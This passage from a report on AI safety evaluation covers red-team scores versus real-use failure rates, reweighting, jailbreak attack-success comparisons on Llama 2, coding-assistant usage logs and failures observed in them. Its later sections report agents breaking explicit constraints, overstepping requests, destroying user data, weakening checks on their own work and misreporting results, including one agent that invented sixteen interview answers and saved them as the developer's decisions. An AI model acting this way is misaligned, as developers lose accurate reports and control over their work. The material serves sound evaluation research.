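| Malicious | 0.1% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

For model A, the two rates are

red-team set: 0.10 × 0.02% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.70 × 20% ≈ 14.2%

in use: 0.989 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.050%

The same calculation for model B gives a failure rate of 7.2% on the red-team set and 0.079% in use. B fails half as often as A on the red-team set but about 1.6 times as often in use, so the ranking reverses.

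About 40% of A's failures in use come from ordinary requests, which account for only 0.002 percentage points of its red-team score. Halving A's failure rate on malicious requests would lower its red-team score from 14.2% to 7.2%, but would reduce its failures in use by only a fifth.

Changing the mix of requests can reverse the ranking of models A and B only because A is better on ordinary requests and B is better on malicious ones. If one model failed less often on every kind of request, it would rank higher under any mix. Publishing a failure rate for each kind of request, rather than a single score, lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the mix.

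Results from general chat are similar. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts with the same models' failure rates in ChatGPT. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in ChatGPT but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts. Across 13 larger changes in failure rates, the tests predicted the direction correctly in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the tests could not show a change.

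### Reweighting a test to match real use

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use (P) can correct a red-team score by weighting each prompt by its kind's share of P divided by that kind's share of the red-team set (Q). In the invented example, each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 9.89, each security-related prompt 0.05 and each malicious prompt about 0.0014. If conditional invariance holds, the weighted failure rate equals, on average, the failure rate in real use.

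The correction makes the estimate much noisier. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each prompt's weight. For 1,000 prompts from the red-team set, it is about 102, because nearly all the weight falls on the 100 ordinary prompts. The corrected estimate is therefore roughly as precise as one from 102 prompts drawn from P. This is a rule of thumb, since it ignores how failures vary between kinds of prompt.

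A hundred ordinary prompts are far too few to compare A with B. There is a 92% chance that neither model fails on any of them. In that case, if the other prompts turn out as expected, the weighted rates are 0.030% for A and 0.020% for B, which still ranks the models in the wrong order. A single ordinary failure would add almost one percentage point to a model's estimate, about twenty times A's true rate.

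An evaluator who drew the prompts from P would not need weights but would still need a large sample, because A would fail on average once in about 2,000 such prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need more than 100,000 prompts for each model.

Reweighting cannot estimate the failure rate on kinds of request that Q leaves out. If the red-team set had no ordinary prompts, A's results would establish only that malicious and security-related requests contribute 0.030 percentage points to its failure rate in use. The other 98.9% of requests could add anywhere from 0 to 98.9 points. Similarly, a test made up of single messages cannot measure failures that arise only in long sessions.

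Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common the category is in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 4.9% of its hateful or toxic ones. These categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated exposure of about 1.1 in 100,000 for self-harm and 6.9 in 100,000 for hateful or toxic content, a sixfold difference, although the failure rates differ only about twofold.

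This calculation still assumes that models fail as often on benchmark prompts as on real ones in the same category, and that Claude's users ask for the same things as WildChat's. Failure rates on a red-team set should not be treated as lower bounds on the risk in use, though Yu and colleagues also suggest treating benchmark failure rates this way. Model A fails about 285 times as often on the invented set as in use.

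Even the shares in P are hard to determine for coding agents. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that later inputs can depend on the model's earlier responses, the interface and the user's workflow, so specifying a distribution does not establish that future use will follow it. An agent that opens more files will encounter more hostile ones, so two agents given the same first requests may face different versions of P.

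A failure rate in use also differs from a rate of harm, because reviewers may catch some failures before they cause any. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a legal example in which one study links benchmark scores to defects in drafts and another measures how many defects lawyers catch. Multiplying the two results is justified only if both apply to the same drafts and review works equally well for every system. Combining an assistant's rate of insecure code with the share of vulnerabilities that code reviewers usually catch needs the same justification.

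### What a test without failures proves

Even when P and Q are the same, a test with no failures may be weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model causes harm on one prompt in 1,000, the chance that it gets through n independent prompts without harm is 0.999ⁿ. Kaur puts this chance at 59.4% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to bring it below 5%.

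The same arithmetic gives an upper bound. If the true rate were 0.57%, or about one in 174, a test of 520 prompts would produce no failures only 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. This bound applies to Q, and extending it to P again requires a linking assumption. If the 520 prompts came from the invented red-team set, the bound for use would be about 5.7%, because ordinary requests are 9.89 times as common in use as in the test. This holds even if each kind of request has the same failure rate in both.

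Kaur also uses the likelihood ratio to work out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. This is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If an unsafe model causes one harm in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one causes one in 2,000, the probability of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59.4% for the unsafe model and 77.1% for the acceptable one, which gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

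Clean results are much more informative about common harms. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the ratio falls to 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. Even a test with one failure would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

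These figures assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain near-duplicates written from the same template. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%.

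The harm rates in all these calculations are assumed, not measured on any model. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and has a professional interest in how companies test AI. But the mathematics is simple, and anyone can repeat it with other rates.

### The case for testing on unusual prompts

A random sample of ordinary requests will probably miss rare, severe harms. If one request in a million leads to disaster, an assistant that receives a million requests a day will cause about one disaster a day, but a random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a request.

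The severity of failures also affects which model is safer. The rates in the worked example count every failure equally, but helping someone write ransomware may do far more damage than leaving a minor flaw in an internal tool. If a failure on a malicious request is more than about four times as harmful as any other failure, B causes less expected harm than A despite failing more often. In that case, the red-team set ranks the models correctly, unlike the overall failure rate.

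Attackers also look for prompts that work and repeat them, so the average over past traffic is a poor guide to what they can achieve. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 99% of the time against A and 88% against B. The attacker's share of P can also change quickly. Once someone puts hostile instructions in a popular software package, many agents may read them the same day, even though no earlier usage log contains anything like them.

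A skilled attack can be more informative than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that result is as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts without a harm, when the evaluator is trying to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure the success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model does not help an evaluator tell them apart. A campaign counts as one trial even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply.

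These arguments support different purposes of testing. One reproduced case is enough to show that a failure is possible, as in Mook's defence of artificial experiments, but it does not show how often the failure occurs. The point about attackers justifies using adversarial prompts to probe the worst case. It also justifies ranking models by their resistance to attack, provided the test attacks resemble those that real attackers would use. Rare, severe harms are a good reason to test unlikely prompts and to give serious failures more weight when ranking models. None of these arguments makes an uncorrected red-team score a valid estimate of how often an assistant fails in use.

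### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often don't support the comparisons researchers draw from them, such as rankings of attack resistance. For a comparison to be sound, the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing for the claim at hand (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its quantity (measurement validity).

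Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison of two ways to make Llama 2, an open model, comply with harmful requests. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while GCG got one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked a version of Llama 2 the same harmful questions 50 times each, with a high setting for randomness and no attack, 83% of the questions got a harmful answer at least once. The best attack in an earlier study of those questions had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

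The prompts may not be harmful either. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The team found that answering only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Coding tests have the same problem if they count an explanation of a well-known attack as a failure.

Equally safe systems can also appear to differ because of errors by the judge, which is usually another model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that classifies 80% of their answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

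Judge errors distort estimates of rare failures even more. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Model A's measured failure rate on the invented red-team set would be 13.6%, close to the true 14.2%. On a sample of real use, its measured rate would be about 1.04%, more than twenty times the true 0.050%, and nearly all the flagged failures would be false alarms.

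If assistants A and B were red-teamed under the same rules with a perfect judge, their scores would validly measure resistance to those prompts. Using the scores to compare failure rates in real use would still fail the requirement of conceptual coherence, because the test prompts differ from those users send. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to produce examples of bad behaviour from this requirement, since it makes no such comparison.

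### Oversampling risky cases and correcting for it

Evaluators can concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate a rate in real use if they know how much they have oversampled each case. If a request was 50 times as likely to enter the test as it would have been in a random sample, it should count one-fiftieth as much. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this for content on an online platform. Safety models give each item a risk score, and the system picks high-scoring items more often for review. The score is not used to decide whether an item breaks the rules. The system weights each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimate reflects what people saw.

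Some oversampling of malicious requests can make an estimate more precise, but too much can make it less precise. In the invented example, the most efficient sample for estimating A's failure rate in use would take about 91% of its prompts from ordinary requests, 6.5% from security-related ones and 2.6% from malicious ones. Malicious requests would be 26 times as common as in P, and the variance of the estimate would be about half that of a random sample. With the red-team set's 70% malicious requests, the variance would be about four times that of a random sample. The evaluator would need rough failure rates in advance to find the best split.

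Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to a model's answers, since a model may refuse a request once and comply later. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests got a harmful answer, but 74% got at least one within 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request. To avoid drawing so many samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version and sampled from that. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

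This method needs access to a model's internals, and it estimates the chance of a bad answer to a given prompt, not how often users send that prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to turn out badly. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn that for the rarest events, existing estimators can be systematically biased or wrongly return zero.

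Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by measuring each test prompt's chance of producing a bad answer, then extrapolating from the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in a set of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

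Oversampling could also help evaluators who replay real traffic. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the skew afterwards. The sample would still include only situations found in the old traffic. If a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, reweighting old conversations will not show how it misuses that tool. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a score weighted by real use and a separate test of rare, serious failures, which would at least keep readers from confusing the two.

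## Usage logs: what developers ask coding assistants to do

To correct a test for the mix of requests in real use, an evaluator first has to know that mix. The main evidence is usage logs, which record exchanges between developers and their assistants. These logs are hard to obtain because they also contain the developer's code and sometimes passwords or access keys. Researchers have therefore asked volunteers to publish their sessions, collected sessions already public on GitHub, or worked with a company's private logs and published only totals.

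### SWE-chat

SWE-chat relies on volunteers who install an open-source tool from the company Entire. The tool saves a transcript of each session with a coding agent alongside the code, links the transcript to the developer's commits (saved changes to the code), and records whether the agent or the developer wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories (project folders with their full history) that contain these transcripts, and download them.

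The first release, in April 2026, held about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts, from 589 users and 707 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and nearly all the rest used one of seven other agents, including Codex and Cursor.

A language model labelled each prompt with its main purpose. The largest specific group, 18.2% of prompts, was requests for the agent to explain existing code or behaviour. Another 12.6% concerned git, the program that tracks a project's versions. Requests for new code and requests for debugging each made up 12.1%. Restructuring code, writing tests and connecting systems made up 13.5% in total, and the remaining 31.5% fitted none of these categories.

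The "other" group is probably so large because the model labelled each prompt without the conversation around it. A prompt like "Yes, the second one" is meaningless without that context. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Two people who labelled 90 prompts separately agreed on 68 of them, and the model matched the labels they settled on in 76 cases out of 100. Another labeller could therefore easily change the order of git, new code and debugging.

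A single prompt can leave out much of what happened in a session. In one exchange from the collection, a developer asked the agent to update the project's README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the developer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The second prompt reads like an ordinary documentation request, and only the transcript shows that the first attempt had gone wrong.

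Agents did much more than write code in these sessions. Over 45% of their 2 million tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files or git. Reading files made up 14.7% and editing them 14.0%. Programs that connect to other computers, such as ssh and curl, made up only 1.6%, but still more than 31,000 calls. A safety test that asks for a piece of code and scores the text would miss nearly all of this activity.

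Baumann and colleagues sort sessions into three coding modes by who wrote the committed code:

- In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of it, which the team calls vibe coding.
- In 33.9% the developer and the agent both contributed.
- In 25.0% the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other help, such as explanations, debugging or git.

The team also had a model classify users by their behaviour over a whole session. "Expert nitpickers" keep a steady goal and correct the details, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" change the goal as they go. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in vibe-coding sessions, where they made up 36.7%. Mind changers made up 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. These shares are rough, because the model matched the agreed human labels in only 69 of 100 sessions.

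In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent after another 4.5%, together about half of all turns. These turns are not all failures, because pushback includes supplying missing information and changing the requirements as well as reporting that something is broken. The labelling model correctly distinguished pushback from ordinary continuation in 79 of 100 test cases, so the true rate could differ noticeably from 46%.

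*Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, describes the same way of working. Developers mostly corrected partial results rather than describing the task completely at the start. Their corrections were often only a few words, such as "Nope, still gray." When something broke, they tended to report the symptom or paste the error message and leave the assistant to find the cause.

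### AgentLogs

SWE-chat includes only sessions that developers chose to publish. It also misses abandoned work, because a transcript reaches GitHub only if the developer commits some code. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using logs from GitHub's own cloud service, where coding agents work unattended on tasks that developers give them. GitHub publishes the log of every run in a public repository, whether or not the run succeeded. The website shows only abridged logs, so the team downloaded the full versions through GitHub's API.

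The AgentLogs team checked public repositories with at least ten stars from users and collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 of them, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. A session in AgentLogs is a single run of the agent, so it corresponds to one prompt in SWE-chat, not a whole session. For example, in one task on the repository of Microsoft's VS Code editor, a first session addressed a reviewer's comment, and a second resolved the resulting conflicts with other people's changes.

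About half the sessions (49.5%) began on a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project), usually when someone mentioned the agent in a comment or review. Another 18.0% began when a developer assigned an issue to the agent, and about 19% began with a prompt typed directly, for instance on GitHub's website. Many requests therefore arrive in the middle of an existing discussion. Richards and colleagues warn that the text that triggered a session is often missing from the session's record and can be difficult to extract from the full log.

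Even a complete log can misrepresent how often developers make a particular request. Requests for a code review account for 5.6% of all sessions, but almost all of them fall within two weeks in late 2025, probably because GitHub briefly recorded reviews as agent sessions. A count of sessions also includes repeated attempts at the same task. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which covers 7,581 pull requests by the same Copilot agent and examines 20 of them closely, describes developers who assigned one issue to the agent several times to explore different solutions.

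In AgentLogs, 37.4% of tool calls use the shell and 39.9% view, search or edit files, which is similar to SWE-chat. Richards and colleagues did not sort the requests by purpose, so AgentLogs does not yet provide a second estimate of what developers ask for. Copilot carried out 98.8% of the runs, so the dataset also covers essentially one product.

### Reports from the companies

Companies that sell coding assistants can see private projects, which the public collections leave out. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov of JetBrains, which makes code editors, analysed 4,782 sessions from the everyday work of the company's users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In both studies, a model assigned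 the labels and the company published only totals.

| What the developer wanted | SWE-chat prompts | JetBrains messages | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code or features | 12.1% | 18.9% | 25% |
| Fixing or debugging | 12.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Understanding existing code | 18.2% | 6.1% (longer sessions only) | part of the 14% for planning and exploring |
| Git, or operating software | 12.6% (git only) | not given | 17% |

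Building and fixing together account for 24% of SWE-chat prompts, 45% of JetBrains messages and 51% of Claude Code sessions. These shares differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Anthropic gave each session one label, so a session spent fixing a bug counts as fixing even if the developer also asked questions. Baumann and colleagues labelled every SWE-chat prompt separately, and their large "other" group lowers the remaining shares. Without that group, building and fixing would make up about 35% of SWE-chat prompts.

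Developers also differ in what they ask for. Slinko and colleagues applied their own classifier to longer sessions from SWE-chat and two other public collections, and still found visibly different mixes of requests in each. They conclude that no single mix is realistic for all coding agents, and that benchmark designers should state which users they have in mind. There is no figure for the classifier's accuracy against human labels, although three different models agreed on 76.1% of its labels.

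Session length varies even more. The JetBrains sessions average about three user messages, and half of them contain only one. A typical Claude Code session in Anthropic's data has about four turns. Richards and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which 13.5 million Copilot conversations averaged about seven turns. SWE-chat sessions average almost 13 prompts. A few very long sessions can greatly raise an average, but people who install a tool to record their work with agents probably also use agents more intensively than most.

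Two studies disagree on whether Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that it paused to ask for clarification more often, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked a question in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. The studies cover different users and mostly different months, and neither tested why their results differ.

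*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's main study of its coding agent, Codex, compares people with personal accounts, people in client organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Software work was the largest category in all three groups and included writing, understanding and checking code, setting up environments and managing repositories. OpenAI's staff also used Codex for research, planning, recruiting and sales. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is unusually favourable to such tools and does not represent a typical organisation.

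Use of coding assistants for work other than programming is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers who are not developers made up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. In Anthropic's data, writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions in seven months. A safety test with only programming tasks would miss this growing share of use.

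### Real and simulated developers

Evaluators who cannot get real logs often use a language model to simulate the developer. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such simulations resemble real work in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*. They paid 1,246 experienced developers to run a VS Code extension for three days while working on their own industrial projects. The extension recorded 4.63 million actions of eight types, including edits, switches between files, terminal commands and requests to a coding agent. For each real sequence of actions, a language model then generated a simulated one of the same length, based on the developer's job, experience and main technologies.

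The simulated developers mostly edited code and moved between files, while real developers spent more of their actions reading. About 40% of real developers' actions were placing the cursor or selecting text, and another 13% were switching views. Their actions came in bursts, about a tenth of a second apart, with pauses of tens of seconds between bursts, whereas the simulated actions were around one second apart.

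Real developers also made more false starts than simulated ones. One developer fixing a crash in a login function opened a settings file and the README before returning to the code. The developer then added a check, undid it, wrote a different one, ran the tests, saw one fail and corrected the code again. A simulated developer adding a feature opened the right file, made two edits, wrote a test and ran it. The tasks differed, so these two examples only illustrate the pattern, but Li and colleagues report that simulated traces rarely included such exploration and correction.

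Li and colleagues then asked models to infer from a trace what the developer was trying to do. Given the real traces alone, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on the first try 13.57% of the time. Models scored much higher on earlier, simulated benchmarks, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that simulation makes models look better than they are. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the benchmarks differ in more than the source of their data.

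In their more direct training experiment, Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, scored 2.53% on the real traces before any extra training. Training on real traces raised this to 5.84%, while training on simulated ones lowered it to 1.97%. Training on simulated traces first and real ones afterwards gave the best result, 7.63%. Results for two other small models followed the same pattern, so simulated data was useful as a supplement to real data but not as a replacement for it.

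Only one of the eight recorded actions is a request to an agent, so these results mostly concern what developers do between prompts. They still matter for safety tests because false starts can leave half-finished edits and failing tests in the project, and an agent that starts work at that point has more chances to overwrite work the developer wanted to keep. A simulated project where every earlier step went smoothly would lack those chances.

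### How common malicious and security-related requests are

None of these studies reports what share of coding requests are malicious. The categories used for SWE-chat, the JetBrains sessions and Claude Code describe the type of work, such as debugging or planning, so a request to write a password stealer would count as new code. There is therefore no measured figure to replace the 0.1% share used in the worked example above.

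Anthropic's report on autonomy covers almost a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude, nearly half of them in software engineering. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic grouped similar calls together. One of the riskiest groups, with an average rating of 6.0, consisted of calls that built hidden functions to steal access keys while looking like normal features. Anthropic describes higher-risk actions as rare but gives no percentage.

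Using these data as a base rate has two further problems. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, so part of the "real" traffic is other people's safety tests. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the results could miss a lone attacker with an unusual method.

The available figures on security-related work in general are narrow. In AgentLogs, an alert about security, code quality or test coverage started 0.3% of sessions. This figure includes non-security alerts and excludes security fixes that developers requested in a comment or an issue. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined ChatGPT conversations that contain code, not agent sessions, and found only six follow-up messages that asked for secure coding, which suggests that developers seldom mention security explicitly in such chats.

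Measured shares of harmful requests exist for general chat, such as the WildChat figures for self-harm and hateful content cited earlier. These are a poor substitute for data on coding assistants because they cover different harms and different users. Reports of individual attackers whom a provider has caught would not give a rate either, since calculating one also requires the total number of requests.

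Researchers could search the public logs for malicious prompts, but the result would be hard to interpret. If 0.1% of SWE-chat's prompts were malicious, a classifier with the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example would flag about 206 malicious prompts and almost 2,300 harmless ones, so people would have to check every flagged prompt. Even a perfect count would probably understate malicious use among developers in general, because people writing malware have little reason to publish their transcripts. The search would also miss prompt injection, which does not appear in the user's prompt.

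### How well the logs represent developers

SWE-chat's 589 users are early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, which affects the results. Baumann and colleagues grouped the English prompts by topic, and one of the two topics with the most pushback was fixing problems with the data that version-control tools store. Entire's product stores this kind of data, and 61% of the prompts on that topic came from Entire, so the pushback may not reflect a common frustration among developers.

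Because abandoned sessions are missing, agents look more successful than they are. On the team's scale from 0 to 100, the recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2. If one session in five had been abandoned and would have been rated zero, the true average would be 58.6. AgentLogs includes failed runs, but only from popular public repositories, and only 2.18% of the repositories in its search had used the service.

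Neither public collection includes company code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents might do worse on old, undocumented company code and better on well-organised internal libraries, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The JetBrains data, the Claude Code data and the traces from paid volunteers cover more than public code, but outsiders cannot inspect the raw records. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in how their products appear. Anthropic excludes automated Claude Code sessions, in which no person takes part, although it describes them as a substantial share of activity.

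Code completion is almost entirely missing from repository data. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) write in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that it is essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether a developer accepted a completion tool's suggestions. Agents often, but not always, leave marks such as their name on a commit. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents throughout its sample of new projects and concluded that much of their activity still went undetected.

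All of these logs also go out of date quickly. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of SWE-chat sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Some of that rise may reflect new users rather than new habits, since the number of repositories more than tripled between April and September and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The cause makes little difference for estimating failure rates in use, because the mix of sessions changed either way. In Anthropic's data, fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. A test weighted by the October shares would have given these tasks about 1.7 times their share of real use six months later.

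## Failures observed in everyday coding sessions

Usage logs also record what goes wrong when nobody is trying to make an assistant fail. Most of the failures researchers have found in the logs waste a developer's time, but a few destroy data or leave security flaws in the code.

### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, which some developers publish with their code. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat. Developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor in about 12,200 sessions, and a command-line agent such as Claude Code in about 8,300.

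The team defines misalignment as a visible breakdown between developer and agent. They count an episode only if the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer then objected or corrected the agent in the chat. This excludes cases where a developer deletes bad code without mentioning it.

The language model GPT-5.4 read each session in full, because a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It proposed 29,896 episodes, each with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it rejected almost half of them, some because the developer had shown no dissatisfaction and others because the work the agent had supposedly skipped may have happened outside the chat log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

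GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into seven types. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
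| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Agent did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Agent ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

One developer asked for a small change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Another asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled endlessly. A third asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts of the task were complete, but the developer immediately got an error about a missing database column.

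A benchmark that scores only whether the finished code works would detect only faulty code, which appears in fewer than one episode in five. The most common cause of failure, in 36.5% of episodes, was that the agent did not follow a clear instruction. Vague or ambiguous instructions accounted for 15.4%, and in 26.9% the cause was unclear from the log.

Episodes were more frequent in editors (0.132 per developer message) than on the command line (0.051). But damage caused by command-line agents was more likely to reach systems outside the project (7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in editors). Editor and command-line users also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the reason for these differences.

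Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward writing working code more than following a developer's restrictions, which is harder to score.

Misalignment also tended to recur within a project. When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also did 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. The 20,574 sessions therefore provide less information than the same number of independent sessions would.

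### What the failures cost and who caught them

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer who wanted help with passwordless login said the agent's changes to the cloud configuration had destroyed existing users' data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the user records again.

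The 0.07% figure is imprecise because severity was the label GPT-5.4 got wrong most often. In a sample of 100 episodes, its severity label matched the one two people had agreed on 64% of the time. The team also repeated the procedure on 500 sessions using Claude Opus 4.8. The two models' labels often differed on whether an episode had damaged anything, but hard-to-reverse damage was below 2% in both sets. Serious damage was rare among the episodes, but it could be several times as common as 0.07%.

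Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution visible in the chat. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3.0%, the agent corrected itself. Agents may catch their own mistakes more often than this, because a mistake that an agent fixed before the developer objected would not have counted as an episode.

Tang and colleagues argue that the low level of damage depends on developers watching closely and stepping in early. If so, the same agent could do more harm when it works unattended, and a damage rate from supervised sessions would not apply to unsupervised ones.

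For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), researchers at Transluce looked for failures whether or not the developer complained. They had a model compare agents' claims with the commands and test results in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. They found severe overselling, meaning claims of success that were blatantly false or had serious consequences, in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, they found severe cases of agents weakening or bypassing checks on their work.

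In one case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the developer about a plan. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers, saved them as the developer's decisions and presented a summary. The developer asked where the answers had come from.

A second model challenged every severe finding, which should have removed many false alarms. Omissions were harder to catch than false statements because the judge had to check the whole session for what was missing. The 1.8% is therefore more likely too low than too high for this group of developers.

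### Security flaws in SWE-chat

Complaints don't reliably reveal insecure code, since a vulnerable login page works normally until someone attacks it. Baumann and colleagues therefore scanned the code in SWE-chat with Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known dangerous patterns. They scanned each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the files the commit changed.

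| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Developer and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, at least 99% (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many apparent vulnerabilities per line as commits that developers wrote alone. In one example, an agent inserted user-controlled text directly into a shell command, so a malicious user could add a command that deletes files.

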